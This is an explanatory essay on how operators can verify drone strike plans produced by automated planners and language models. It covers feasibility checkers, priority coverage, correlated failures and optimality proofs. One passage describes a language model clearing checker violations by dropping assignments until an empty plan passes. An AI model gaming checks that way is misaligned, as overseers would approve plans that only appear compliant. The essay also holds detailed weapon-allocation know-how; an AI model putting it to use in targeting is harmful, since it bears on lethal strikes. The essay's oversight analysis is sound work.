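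A date beside each target for when someone last confirmed what it was would be useful and easy to add. It has to be the date of the evidence, because a ten-year-old judgment can look recent if the database shows when a clerk last saved the entry.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said at a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Washington on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information,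 time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

Her testimony was about AI targeting in general and does not establish what happened at Minab. The CE-MRS results give her testimony some support. Most participants still ended with errors they had not found, even though they could question the plan and change its data, which an operator with only an approve button could not do.

### Sorting the hard constraints

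Once the data are as accurate as possible, the operator can check whether the plan obeys the rules. Schneider and colleagues call a plan infeasible if a robot lacks the capability for its task, if a task starts before one that must precede it, or if a robot has no valid route. Military plans must follow additional rules. How hard a rule is to check depends mainly on how many lines of the plan it involves.

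Some constraints concern a single assignment. For each line of the example plan, the operator might have to confirm that

- the drone is ready to fly;
- the target is within its range;
- its warhead suits the target;
- the target is outside every no-strike area;
- the route avoids closed airspace;
- the arrival time falls within the permitted window.

A plan with 20 assignments and six constraints on each requires 120 checks. A person with the right data can do any one of them, but at ten seconds each, all 120 would take 20 minutes. Even simple checks can be easy to get wrong. A target 38 km away seems within reach of a drone with a range of 40 km, but if the drone has to take a 44 km route around closed airspace, it will not arrive.

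Other constraints involve several assignments at once, so a plan can break them even if each line is acceptable on its own. For example, a plan might use seven heavy warheads when the unit has only six, which an operator can find by counting. Interference is harder to check because it depends on which drones are near each other. Smoke from one explosion may blind the next drone's camera, or two drones may need the same radio channel. Twenty drones make 190 pairs, so a single rule about pairs adds more checks than all six single-line rules together. Checking pairs also misses some limits. If a relay can carry signals from eight drones at a time, nine drones exceed its limit even though any two of them would be fine.

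To check constraints that involve time, the operator has to picture how the vehicles will move. One such constraint is deconfliction, which means keeping the vehicles out of one another's way. Two routes that cross on a map are harmless if the drones reach the crossing a minute apart, but two drones on the same route can collide if the one behind is faster. Software could check the distance between every pair of drones once a second. A ten-minute flight would require 114,000 comparisons, which a computer can finish almost instantly.

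Even this can miss a collision. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 50 metres a second each, and the rule requires 30 metres between them. They may be 50 metres apart at one check and 50 metres apart again at the next, having met in between. A better method calculates the moment when they are closest. If $r$ is the position of one drone relative to the other and $v$ is its relative velocity, and both fly straight at constant speed, that moment comes after a time

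$$t^{*} = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^{2}}$$

and the distance is then $|r + v\,t^{*}|$. If $t^{*}$ falls before or after the straight stretch of flight, the closest point is at the nearer end of that stretch. The software repeats the calculation for each stretch.

Sequence rules set the required order of events. For example, drone 3 may have to destroy a radar before drones 4 to 12 come within the radar's range. An operator can easily check that the planned times follow this order, but drone 3 may fail. If its chance of success is 0.5, the other nine drones will fly towards a working radar half the time, even if they all keep to the schedule. The rule has to specify what they do in that case, such as wait or turn back, and someone has to check that they can.

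### An independent feasibility checker

Computers are well suited to all these tests. Checking a given plan requires no search, although finding the best plan may require a long one. A feasibility checker is a program that goes through every line of a finished plan, and every relevant combination of lines, and lists each rule the plan breaks. It checks the example plan in well under a second. It can be short enough for an engineer to read in full, which is seldom true of a planner and its solver.

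The checker's output should include the margins. A drone that reaches its target with 15 km of range to spare and one that arrives with 200 metres to spare both pass, but a slight headwind would keep the second from reaching its target. If the checker lists the smallest margins first, the operator knows where to spend the little time available.

A checker adds little if it repeats the planner's mistakes. Suppose a database gives a distance as 30 nautical miles, which is 55.6 km, and the planner's code reads it as 30 km. A drone with a range of 50 km then appears to have range to spare. If the checker uses the same code to calculate distances, it will approve that line of the plan. Ideally, a different team writes the checker from the written rules, without looking at the planner. This lowers the risk of a shared error, but two teams can still misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

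It is just as important that the checker's data be separate from the planner's. If a hospital joined the no-strike list this morning and the planner still has yesterday's copy, a checker that reads the planner's copy will pass a strike on the hospital. The checker should fetch the list from the office that maintains it. At Minab, a checker that compared the targets only with the main intelligence database would have found no conflict. One that could also read the system with the analyst's 2019 note might have stopped the strike, provided someone had connected the two.

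The explanation tools in the CE-MRS study show the weakness of a check that uses the same data as the planner. In one published example, the ambulance's speed is given as 40 metres a second, five times the true figure. When the user asks about giving one of the ambulance's tasks to the dump truck, the software uses the same planner and the same wrong speed to work out the alternative. It reports that the total time would rise from about 46 minutes to 63, which makes the original plan look good. The explanation is useful only because it also displays the speed, which a person who knows ambulances can see is wrong.

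Checking data against independent sources causes false alarms, because databases often differ for harmless reasons such as two spellings of a street name. If each of ten targets has a 5 per cent chance of a harmless mismatch, about 40 per cent of plans will raise at least one alarm. Someone then has to find out which source is right, because the checker cannot. If staff learn to dismiss the alarms, the checker stops being useful.

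The checker should also run on the orders sent to the drones. Software may convert the approved list into another format before sending it, and an error at that step would send the drones incorrect orders even though the operator's screen showed the correct ones.

A checker can test only the constraints that someone has written down, so the operator should be able to see the list it uses.

### Planners with and without a guarantee

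Many planners satisfy their constraints by construction. A greedy planner can exclude every forbidden pairing before it picks the largest gain. A local search can reject any exchange that would break a rule. A branch-and-bound solver discards groups of plans that violate a constraint. If the code is correct, none of these methods will produce a plan that breaks a rule the planner was given, so when a separate checker finds a violation, the likely cause is a programming fault or a difference between the planner's data and the checker's.

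The guarantee disappears if a designer turns a rule into a penalty. Suppose a planner subtracts 50 points for entering closed airspace. It will still send a drone through if the strike gains 80, because the net score is 30 points higher. A penalty can be a sensible way to treat a preference, but using one for a prohibition is a serious mistake. An operator cannot tell from the list of pairings whether the designer used a rule or a penalty.

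A language model writes out a plan as text, piece by piece, and nothing in that process forces the plan to obey the rules. The model might use the same drone twice, assign seven warheads when there are only six, or overlook a closed area that the orders mention in passing. A strong model may well get all 20 lines of a plan right, but its past accuracy doesn't guarantee that the next plan will be valid. If each line had a 99 per cent chance of being valid, independently of the others, 18 per cent of 20-line plans would contain at least one invalid line.

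Checking the input data matters more as language models do more of the work. Albergotti reports that Maven already receives document summaries from Anthropic's model Claude, and that Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning in future. A summary can also introduce an input error, for example by omitting the only sentence that identifies a building as a school.

Designers can restrict a language model's output to a fixed format, which can ensure that every drone appears exactly once and that every name on the list exists. Range, interference and timing need calculation, so a separate program still has to check them. This checker is a backup when a solver produces the plan, but when a language model writes the plan directly, only the checker enforces these constraints, and no plan should reach the operator without passing it.

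In another arrangement, the language model translates the commander's written orders into formal constraints, and a solver produces the plan. The plan will satisfy every constraint the model wrote. But if the orders forbid strikes near a clinic after 8 a.m. and the model drops the time or the clinic, the solver will produce a feasible plan for the wrong problem. A checker that uses the same translation will not detect the error. The operator, or someone else who has read the orders, has to compare them with the list of constraints, preferably written in plain language. People can do this reasonably well because a list of 15 rules is much shorter than the plan's data and does not change with every new plan.

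When a language-model plan fails the checker, the software can send the list of violations back to the model and ask for another attempt. This often makes sense, but the model can remove violations just by dropping assignments, because a drone held on the ground breaks no rule about range, airspace or interference. Unless the commander has made certain strikes compulsory, a plan that sends no drones at all would pass every check described here.

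## Checking priority coverage and total risk

The operator has to know what a plan achieves as well as whether it is feasible. Priority coverage is how fully a plan deals with the targets the commander ranked highest, and an operator can check part of it in seconds.

When the example plan is listed by drone, it has 20 lines, and a target with no drone assigned does not appear. Software can instead list the plan by target, in the commander's order of priority. This list has ten rows, and an empty row near the top is easy to notice. To check the plan this way, the operator needs the commander's own ranking, because the planning software stores only the values that someone derived from it.

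*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a display that does some of this. In their simulation, one person supervised four unmanned vehicles, one of them armed, while a planner proposed schedules. Bars showed what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks each schedule covered, and the screen listed the tasks it left out. When the operator dragged one of those tasks into the schedule, the planner tried to fit it in and redrew the bars, so the operator could see any loss of coverage elsewhere. The bars are less useful by themselves, because a schedule that covers four of five high-priority tasks shows 80 per cent whichever task is missing.

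The reserve is also easy to count, but the count can leave out a lot. In *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units*, Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2009) give an example from their work for the US Navy. Tomahawks are long-range missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. In the example, a destroyer and a cruiser each carry four Tomahawks in a launcher that can prepare only one at a time. The destroyer has two missiles of type T1, one T2 and one T3. The cruiser has one T1, two T2s and one T3. Two tasks have the same launch time, so each ship must take one. One task needs a T1, and a T2 is the better choice for the other.

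The ships together keep two T1 and two T2 missiles whether the cruiser fires the T1 and the destroyer fires the T2, or they swap tasks. If they swap, each ship keeps one of each type, so they can later launch two T1s, or two T2s, at the same moment. If they don't swap, both T1s are on the destroyer and both T2s are on the cruiser, and neither pair can be launched together. A count of the remaining missiles, even by type, would be the same for both plans.

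Idle vehicles can also be hard to interpret. One of Clare's participants complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed to have nothing to do. A drone may be idle because it is being held in reserve, because it can't reach any remaining target, or because the plan is poor. The display should show the reason.

### Why counting weapons misleads

How well a target is covered depends on the combined chance that the drones assigned to it will destroy it, not just on their number. Two drones that each have a 0.3 chance of destroying a target leave it a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of survival, so together they succeed 51 per cent of the time. One drone with a 0.6 chance succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer who only counts drones would wrongly conclude that the target with two drones is better covered.

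Survival chances multiply, so their logarithms add. Norkin uses this to turn a required chance of success into a sum that a solver can handle. A drone with success probability $p$ contributes $-\ln(1-p)$, and a target meets its requirement if the contributions add up to at least $-\ln \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance that the target survives. A drone with $p = 0.3$ contributes 0.36 and one with $p = 0.6$ contributes 0.92. If the target may survive at most 5 per cent of the time, the total has to reach 3.0, which takes nine of the weaker drones or four of the stronger ones. A screen could show the contributions as blocks filling a bar, so the operator could see which targets fall short without doing arithmetic.

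A plan can have good figures for each target and still be poor if the commander needs all the targets destroyed. If each of ten targets has a 90 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. Norkin also gives a formula for planners that should maximise this joint chance. In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, Wilkening defines the defender's aim as a specified probability that no warhead gets through. An objective function that adds up target values would give nine hits on ten equal targets 90 per cent of the full score, which makes little sense if the missed target is a warhead heading for a city.

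### When the best score leaves out the top target

Suppose two drones are left and neither ever misses. Destroying the top target takes both drones and scores 100. Two lesser targets take one drone each and score 60 each, so the planner correctly calculates that destroying both scores more, at 120, and chooses them. But a priority ranking only puts one target above another and doesn't specify whether two lesser targets can together outweigh a higher one. The numerical values determine that tradeoff even though no one has considered it.

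In the standard formula no target needs two hits, but the optimal plan can still skip the top target. Suppose each drone has a 0.3 chance against the top target and a 0.6 chance against either of the others. One drone gains 30 at the top target or 36 at a lesser one. The optimal plan sends one drone to each lesser target, which gains 72, while sending both to the top target gains 51. The enemy usually defends its most important sites best, so this pattern is probably common.

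Some planners make the priority ranking even harder to see. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, the score for each pairing of interceptor and target combines the target's priority, its closeness to defended sites, and data on position and movement. An operator who sees only the combined score cannot tell how much of it comes from the priority.

Raising the top value from 100 to 130 would fix the case with drones that never miss. To make a ranking hold in every such case, each value has to exceed the sum of the values below it. For ten targets, the staff could use 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. But solvers often stop once they prove a plan is within a set margin of the best, such as 1 per cent. These ten values total 1,023, so a plan could leave out the three lowest targets, worth 7 together, and still be within that margin. Newman and colleagues give a similar warning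 about very unequal weights.

### Weighted sums and goal hierarchies

A planner with several goals can use a weighted sum, which multiplies the score on each goal by a weight and adds the results. Alternatively, it can use a strict hierarchy, in which it first finds the best possible result on the top goal. It then searches only the plans that achieve that result for the best result on the next goal, and continues down the list.

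The Naval Postgraduate School in California compared the two methods during its long project on Tomahawk planning. An officer called the Tomahawk Strike Coordinator had been assigning missile tasks to ships by hand. *A Heuristic for Land-Attack Predesignation* (Hodge, 1999), a thesis from the school, reports that these officers had no written guidance or automated tools for the job. Given the same orders, different staffs would probably produce different plans, and so would the same staff on different days.

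After interviewing coordinators and senior officers, Newman and colleagues gave their planner eight goals, in this order:

1. leave as few missile requirements unmet as possible;
2. avoid ships that are busy with other duties;
3. use up missiles on ships that will soon leave the area;
4. even out the missiles that remain on the other ships;
5. spread the main launches over many ships;
6. spread the backup missiles over many ships;
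7. avoid using a highly capable missile where a simpler one would do;
8. keep the most valuable possible salvo for a later strike.

Only the top goal is about coverage, and it counts every unmet requirement equally, so a plan that misses the most important target does no worse on it than a plan that misses the least important one. Newman and colleagues mention that the goal could account for the tasks' relative priority, but the published model ranks goals, not targets. An operator who hears that a planner "follows the commander's priorities" should ask whether it ranks goals or targets.

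The school tested the methods on 22 invented problems and 13 that an observer had recorded at two naval exercises. The weighted sum and the hierarchy gave the same result on every goal in all 35 problems. The choice between them therefore mattered less than one would expect from the theory, at least for these problems and the weights the school chose. The hierarchy was usually slower because it solves a new problem for each goal, but it never needed more than six minutes.

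The plans that officers had made by hand at the exercises were worse. They left requirements unmet in 10 of the 13 cases, with 11 gaps in one case, although a plan with no gaps existed in every case. Their plans were also worse on the other goals, so the officers had not sacrificed coverage to do better on those. Anyone could have counted the gaps in a finished plan, even though avoiding them was hard.

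Sometimes even the best plan leaves requirements unmet. Newman and colleagues combined the salvos of each strike in one of the exercises, which gave three larger problems, and stopped letting later salvos reuse backup missiles. The best plans for these problems left 4, 3 and 21 requirements unmet. When 21 are unmet, it matters a great deal which targets are affected, but the top goal does not distinguish between one set of 21 and another.

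Newman and colleagues also describe weaknesses of a strict hierarchy. If only one plan is best on the top goal, the planner has to choose it, and the other goals have no effect. The planner also can't give up a little on a higher goal in return for a large gain on a lower one.

This is a serious problem when strikes may fail. Suppose the top goal is to maximise the chance of destroying the top target, and each of the 20 drones in the example plan has a 0.5 chance against it. Every extra drone raises the overall chance slightly, so a strict hierarchy sends all 20 to that target. It is much more sensible to set a required level. If the requirement is 95 per cent, five drones meet it with a 97 per cent chance, and the other 15 can go elsewhere. Newman and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, in which the planner accepts any result within a set fraction of the best before moving to the next goal.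 Someone still has to choose the level or the fraction, but a commander can put "95 per cent on the radar" in an order and an operator can check it, whereas few people could say what a weight of 130 commits them to.

Priorities may also change during an operation. Clare and colleagues tested this with 30 people, who each ran two 20-minute missions with one of three versions of the planner. Ten had fixed weights. Ten could rank one of five goals, such as searching new areas or destroying hostile targets, above the others. The remaining ten could tick any combination of the five, and the planner weighted the ticked goals equally.

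Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. When the orders were to search, people who could choose only one goal found more targets in the first five minutes. But they changed their settings an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could select several goals. Three people in the single-goal group destroyed a target when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think the switching probably led to these errors. Three people are not much evidence, but each had to approve the launch personally, so the approval step did not catch the mistake. A ban on strikes is safer as a hard constraint than as a goal that operators must remember to leave off.

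### Risks that add up

Some of the most important facts about a plan, such as its total risk, don't appear on any single line. Suppose each of the 20 strikes in the example plan has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object. An operator might well accept each strike on its own. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong hit is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. At 2 per cent per strike, it is still 33 per cent. To get it below 5 per cent, each strike would need an error rate of about 1 in 400.

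The 64 per cent depends on independence. If the only possible error is a shift in the map that all the drones use, then either all 20 strikes go wrong or none do, and the chance of at least one wrong hit is just 5 per cent. When the strikes have error chances $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and nobody knows how the errors are connected, all that follows is

$$\max_i e_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one error}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i e_i\Big)$$

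For the example plan, the chance of at least one wrong hit is between 5 and 100 per cent. The expected number of wrong hits is the sum of the error chances, 20 × 0.05 = 1, however the errors are connected. But this number is the same for a plan that will probably make a mistake or two and a plan that has a small chance of making 20, so the operator needs both figures.

Expected civilian harm adds up in the same way, and the average can be just as uninformative. Twenty strikes that are each expected to kill 0.2 civilians have an expected total of 4 deaths. A plan with 19 harmless strikes and one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing 40 people has the same expected total. A display that gives only the average would make these plans look alike. The operator needs the running total and the worst plausible outcome, even though lawyers disagree about which strikes to judge together.

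### Failures with a shared cause

Shared causes also make success figures too optimistic, as in the earlier case of two drones and one jammer. With three drones at $p = 0.5$, the same three lines in the plan give an 87.5 per cent chance of destroying the target if the drones are independent, but a 50 per cent chance if they all succeed or fail together.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose jamming stops every drone 20 per cent of the time, and without jamming each drone succeeds independently 62.5 per cent of the time. Each drone then has an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The chance that at least one of three drones succeeds is 76 per cent, and adding more drones can never raise it above 80 per cent. A planner that assumes independence would calculate a 99.9 per cent chance for ten drones.

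Missile defence has had this problem for decades. The American Physical Society (APS, 2025) reports that the main American defence against long-range missiles destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of success and their failures were independent, at least one of four would succeed 96 per cent of the time. But APS points out that extra interceptors do not help if they share a design flaw or if none of them can tell a warhead from a decoy. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, a term that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* explains in the same context. Only one test has used a salvo, and it had two interceptors, so there is very little evidence that the failures are independent.

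Software makes shared causes of failure more likely because identical drones run identical code. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Washington research institute CNAS, describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Eight independent failures at the same moment would have been almost impossible. Scharre concludes that militaries must consider the damage that all the autonomous weapons of a type could do together if they begin to fail. Small Wars Journal argues that an error in target recognition today would likewise recur wherever the same AI model was running. It compares this with 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado because of a failure in that one battery's identification system.

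A wrong target location can also make several shots miss together, and the best response to it can look like a mistake. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives an example with four weapons, each of which destroys anything within 7.5 metres (assuming the distances are in metres). The error in the target's location has a standard deviation of 7.5 metres in each direction, and each shot has its own scatter of 1 metre. If all four weapons aim at the supposed location, each has a 39 per cent chance of success. The formula for independent shots would put the group's chance at 86 per cent, but the true figure is about 47 per cent because the shots land close together, often in the wrong place.

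Washburn finds that the best plan is to aim at the corners of a square with 11.7-metre sides around the supposed location. This gives the group an 80 per cent chance, although each shot's own chance falls to 24 per cent. A reviewer who checked the plan line by line would find every line worse than before and might well reject the better plan.

Assuming independence is still a reasonable starting point where no shared cause is likely. Armstrong compared a mathematical model of missile salvos with computer simulations of 486 scenarios. The model was generally very accurate, but less accurate when the missiles tended to succeed or fail together.

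Planners can reduce some shared risks. The Tomahawk model never assigns a backup missile to the ship that fires the main one, and it spreads launches over many ships so that losing one does less damage to the plan. But neither measure helps if the target's coordinates are wrong, because every ship receives the same ones.

Another defence is to launch one drone, check the result, and launch the next only if necessary. With up to three independent drones at $p = 0.5$, the chance of success is still 87.5 per cent, but the attack uses 1.75 drones on average instead of three. If the drone in the air loses its signal, the operator can hold back the others and find out why. Launching one at a time takes longer, and someone has to be able to tell whether the target is destroyed. APS doubts that the American missile-defence system can do that reliably.

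### What a display should show

For the example plan, a good display would put the following totals above the 20 lines.

| Total | Can an operator work it out unaided? | Does it depend on independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying each target, in the commander's order | Yes, but slowly | Yes, where several drones share a target |
| Chance of destroying every target the commander requires | Only with a calculator | Yes |
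| Reserve, by type and location, and what it could still do | The count, but seldom what it could do | No, for the count |
| Expected wrong hits and expected civilian harm | Yes, by adding up the lines | No |
| Chance of at least one wrong hit | Only with a calculator | Yes |
| Coverage after the loss of each thing that drones share | No, except in small plans | Partly |

The last row requires a list of what the drones share, such as a radio relay, a launch site, a software version or a source of coordinates. Software can remove each item in turn, drop the drones that depend on it, and recalculate the coverage. If losing one relay cuts the top target's chance from 97 per cent to zero, the operator should know before approving the plan. An operator without such software can sort the lines by relay and look for a target whose drones all use the same one. Neither method finds a shared cause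 of failure that nobody has listed, such as the date line in the F-22 case, or weather that the planner's model leaves out.

When a total depends on whether failures are independent, the display should give two figures, such as "87.5 per cent if independent, 50 per cent if they fail together". This fits on a screen and is less misleading than either number alone.

People can agree on every total and still disagree about the plan. One commander might accept a likely single error to avoid a small chance of 20, and another might prefer the reverse, although the expected number of errors is 1 in both cases. A formula also can't determine how much of today's coverage to give up to keep drones in reserve for tomorrow. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights takes subjective judgment.

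A commander can make many of these judgments before the planner runs, for example by requiring at least 95 per cent on the two top targets, at most 0.1 expected wrong hits, and four drones in reserve. The operator then checks the plan against these three limits. Sometimes no plan will meet all of them, and the planner should report the conflict instead of applying a compromise without notice. One of the school's students built a similar module for Tomahawk planning, which gives the likely reasons why no ship can take a task and suggests changes to the orders. Moving the earliest or latest launch time was the most effective change. When the limits on reserve and wrong hits conflict, the commander has to decide which one to relax.

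## Checking whether a better plan exists

A plan can meet all the commander's limits and still leave far more target value intact than another plan that also meets them. In the two-drone case, the greedy plan left an expected value of 100 when 40 was possible. A single better plan is enough to show that a plan is not optimal, and anyone can confirm this by computing both scores, but proving that a plan is optimal requires showing that no other feasible plan is better.

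This asymmetry comes from the same theory as NP-hardness. A plan that leaves less than 40 is itself a short proof that such a plan exists. When there is no such plan, nobody knows a type of proof that is short and quick to check in every case. If weapon-target assignment always had such proofs, so would every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that, but nobody has ruled it out. OpenAI's October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow and Gasarch reported, leaves the problem NP-hard and does not supply the missing proofs.

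### Three drones and three targets

Suppose drones A, B and C must each go to a different target, and the planner scores the pairings as follows. Higher scores are better.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Drone B | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Drone C | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The planner proposes sending drone A to target 1, B to target 2 and C to target 3, which scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. Sending A to target 2, B to target 3 and C to target 1 would score 21. An operator who tried the obvious test, swapping two drones at a time, might well conclude that the original plan was the best one. Each of the three possible swaps lowers the total to 14, because one drone gains a point and the other loses five.

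The score rises from 18 to 21 only if all three drones change targets at once. Making the change one swap at a time means passing through a plan that scores 14, so a search that accepts only improvements cannot reach the better plan that way.

No drone scores more than 7 at any target, so no plan for the three drones can score more than 3 × 7 = 21. This proof is easy and does not require examining other plans. A plan can reach 21 because each drone scores 7 at a different target. If all three scored 7 at target 1 and less elsewhere, the bound would still be 21, but no plan could reach it, since only one drone can go to target 1.

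The example only illustrates the logic. A computer can list all six plans instantly, and the Hungarian method solves much larger one-to-one problems.

### Trying changes by hand

In the example plan, an operator could move any of the 20 drones to one of nine other targets, swap any two drones, or rotate any three in either direction. The numbers of changes to try are at most

$$20 \times 9 = 180, \qquad \binom{20}{2} = 190, \qquad 2\binom{20}{3} = 2{,}280$$

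Swapping two drones that share a target changes nothing, so the true counts are usually a little lower. At ten seconds each, checking the moves and swaps would take about an hour, and checking the rotations would take more than six. Ten seconds is optimistic, because each change requires recalculating the survival chances of two or three targets.

A computer can try all of these in well under a second, but longer rotations soon become a problem for it too. There are up to 29,070 rotations of four drones and about 635 million of eight. The local search that Ahuja and colleagues built avoids listing them. It draws a network with one point for each weapon and an arrow from each weapon to every weapon assigned to a different target. The number on an arrow is the change in a target's surviving value if the weapon at the start of the arrow replaces the weapon at its end:

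$$c = V' \left( \frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}} - 1 \right)$$

$V'$ is the target's current surviving value, and each $q$ is the chance that the target survives that weapon. If a target has a surviving value of 25 and a drone with kill probability $p = 0.75$ replaces one with $p = 0.5$, the change is 25 × (0.25/0.5 − 1) = −12.5. A rotation improves the plan if its loop of arrows visits each target at most once and the changes along the loop add up to less than zero.

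Their program looked for loops of up to eight targets. A search with that limit can miss a better plan that requires a longer loop. Suppose nine drones each score 60 at their own target, 61 at the next target around the loop and 0 anywhere else. With every drone at its own target, the total is 540. If every drone moves to the next target, the total is 549. Any other one-to-one plan has at least one drone that scores 0, so its total cannot exceed 8 × 61 = 488. A search that rotates at most eight drones therefore stops at 540. That is less than 2 per cent below the best total, but an operator could not tell this from the failed search.

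Finding a change that improves the plan proves that the plan is not optimal, but trying changes without finding an improvement is only weak evidence that it is. When time is short, it makes sense to start with the suspicious lines. In the two-drone case, an operator who sorted the greedy plan's lines by success probability, lowest first, would see drone 2's 0.1 at the top and could ask what prevents the drone from going where it is effective.

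### Bounds and gaps

With a bound, the operator can limit how much the plan could be losing, which trial changes cannot do. In the two-drone case, the earlier calculation showed that no plan can leave less than 30. The greedy plan leaves 100, so its optimality gap is 70. The best plan leaves 40, so it has a gap of 10 even though no better plan exists.

The planner can remove that last gap by dividing the plans into two groups according to drone 1's target. If drone 1 goes to target A, the lowest total is 100, with drone 2 at B. If drone 1 goes to B, the lowest total is 40, with drone 2 at A. No plan has a total below 40, so the new bound is 40 and the gap is zero.

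Planners usually show the gap as a percentage, which can be misleading because the percentage for the same plan depends on how it is calculated. *Optimal Solutions for the Moving Target Vehicle Routing Problem via Branch-and-Price* (2026) divides the gap by the bound, so with the first bound of 30, the best plan's gap is 10/30, or 33 per cent. Other software divides by the plan's own score, which gives 25 per cent. If the planner measures value destroyed instead of value surviving, the plan scores 160, the bound is 170, and the gap is about 6 per cent. An operator should ask for the gap in points and for the total it refers to.

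The method of computing the bound matters even more. Ahuja and colleagues compared four methods on random problems whose optimal scores they knew. With 20 weapons and 10 targets, the bounds were 0.53, 11.88, 19.00 and 21.32 per cent away from the optimum. The tightest bound took about 0.16 seconds to compute, and the other three took 0.015 seconds or less. The gap reported for an optimal plan could therefore be half a per cent or 21 per cent, depending on which method the software's designer chose. An operator who rejected every plan with a gap above 10 per cent would reject some optimal plans.

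The same thing happens in civilian planning. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for a Truck-as-Hub Vehicle Routing Problem with Drones* (2026) compares two methods of planning deliveries. On problems with 20 customers, their plans were very similar in quality on average. One method proved its plans optimal in every case, while the other's bound remained much weaker. A large gap between a plan and its bound can therefore mean that the plan is poor or that the bound is weak. If the bound is correct, a small gap means that the plan is close to optimal.

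### Second solvers and checkable proofs

When a solver reports a gap of zero, it has completed a proof, but the operator normally sees only the result. The proof is a list of groups that together contain every feasible plan, with a bound for each group. The two-drone case needed only two groups. For 20 weapons and 10 targets, the methods of Ahuja and colleagues examined 101 groups with the tightest bounds and 28,611 with loose bounds that were quick to compute. No operator will read either list, so someone has to trust the solver's code or check its work with other software.

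The simplest check is to run a second solver. If it finds a better plan, the first plan is not optimal. Operators can confirm this without trusting the second solver, because a short program can score both plans. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026), for example, describes an exact solver for a routing problem in which the targets are not fixed in place. The solver proved the optimal values for 12 of 18 test problems, and these proofs showed that four of another program's values were not optimal.

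Agreement between solvers is weaker evidence that no better plan exists. Two programs that improve plans by swapping drones could both stop at 18 in the three-drone example. Running one program many times has the same weakness if every run starts from the same plan. Agreement is stronger evidence if the second solver uses a different method and comes from a different team, as with a feasibility checker.

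In the routing study, a faster version of the exact solver used a looser test for discarding options. It reached the same values on all 12 problems and also finished four of the other six. Those four results may well be optimal, but they come without a proof, and a screen that labelled all 16 results "optimal" would hide that. Even the proved values are exact only to within about 0.00005, because the solver works with rounded numbers. That tolerance is harmless, but a planner may also label a result "optimal" with a tolerance of 1 per cent, which might not be harmless.

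A stronger check is a proof that a separate program can verify. For one-to-one assignment, such proofs are always short. The solver gives each drone and each target a number, so that the two numbers for any pair add up to at least that pair's score. No plan can then score more than the sum of all the numbers. In the three-drone example, 7 for each drone and 0 for each target meet all nine conditions, and the sum is 21. The Hungarian method produces numbers whose sum equals the best score. For 20 drones and 20 targets, the proof is 40 numbers, and a program of a few lines can make the 400 comparisons.

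The general problem has no such shortcut, but a solver can still record each step of its search. A separate checker then confirms that the groups of plans cover every possible plan, that each bound follows from the data, and that no group could contain a better plan. The checker can be far simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to search. However, the record can be very long, and a rigorous checker has to use exact fractions where the solver used rounded decimals.

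The checker also has to start from the real survival formula. One of Ahuja and colleagues' methods replaces each curve in that formula with straight lines that lie just below it, which gives a valid bound. But if a planner optimized this simplified formula and the checker started from it too, the checker would confirm a plan that might not be the best for the real one.

| Check | What it can establish | What the operator still has to trust |
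|---|---|---|
| Trying changes by hand | That the plan is not optimal, if a change helps | That no longer rotation would help, if none of the changes does |
| Bound and gap | The most the plan could be losing | The code that computed the bound |
| Second solver | That the plan is not optimal, if the second plan is better | That the solvers don't share a weakness, if they agree |
| Exact solver | That no plan is better by more than the tolerance | The solver's code and arithmetic |
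| Machine-checked proof | The same, without trusting the solver | The checker and the way someone wrote the problem down for it |

Every row also depends on the input data and the objective function, and even a machine-checked proof would not have caught the copied 0.8.

### How large a problem a solver can finish

In the 2000s, software could not prove large plans optimal. Among problems with equal numbers of weapons and targets, the largest that Ahuja and colleagues solved exactly had 80 of each and took about 16 hours.

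Problem size alone did not predict solving time well. A problem with 40 weapons and 80 targets took 0.03 seconds, while a smaller one with 40 weapons and 10 targets took more than five minutes, and only one of the four methods finished it. When targets outnumber weapons, hardly any target gets a second weapon, so the problem is close to the easy one-to-one case. The example plan has twice as many drones as targets, so it is harder than that case, but it is small enough for solvers to manage.

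In 2025, Bertsimas and Paskov reported a method that handles problems with 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. It finds exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours.

In branch-price-and-cut, the solver chooses a whole package of drones for each target, such as drones 3, 8 and 15 for the radar, instead of deciding about one drone at a time. The surviving value for each package is a fixed number, so the solver only has to add these numbers up. However, 20 different drones can form more than a million packages for each target, and larger fleets can form far more.

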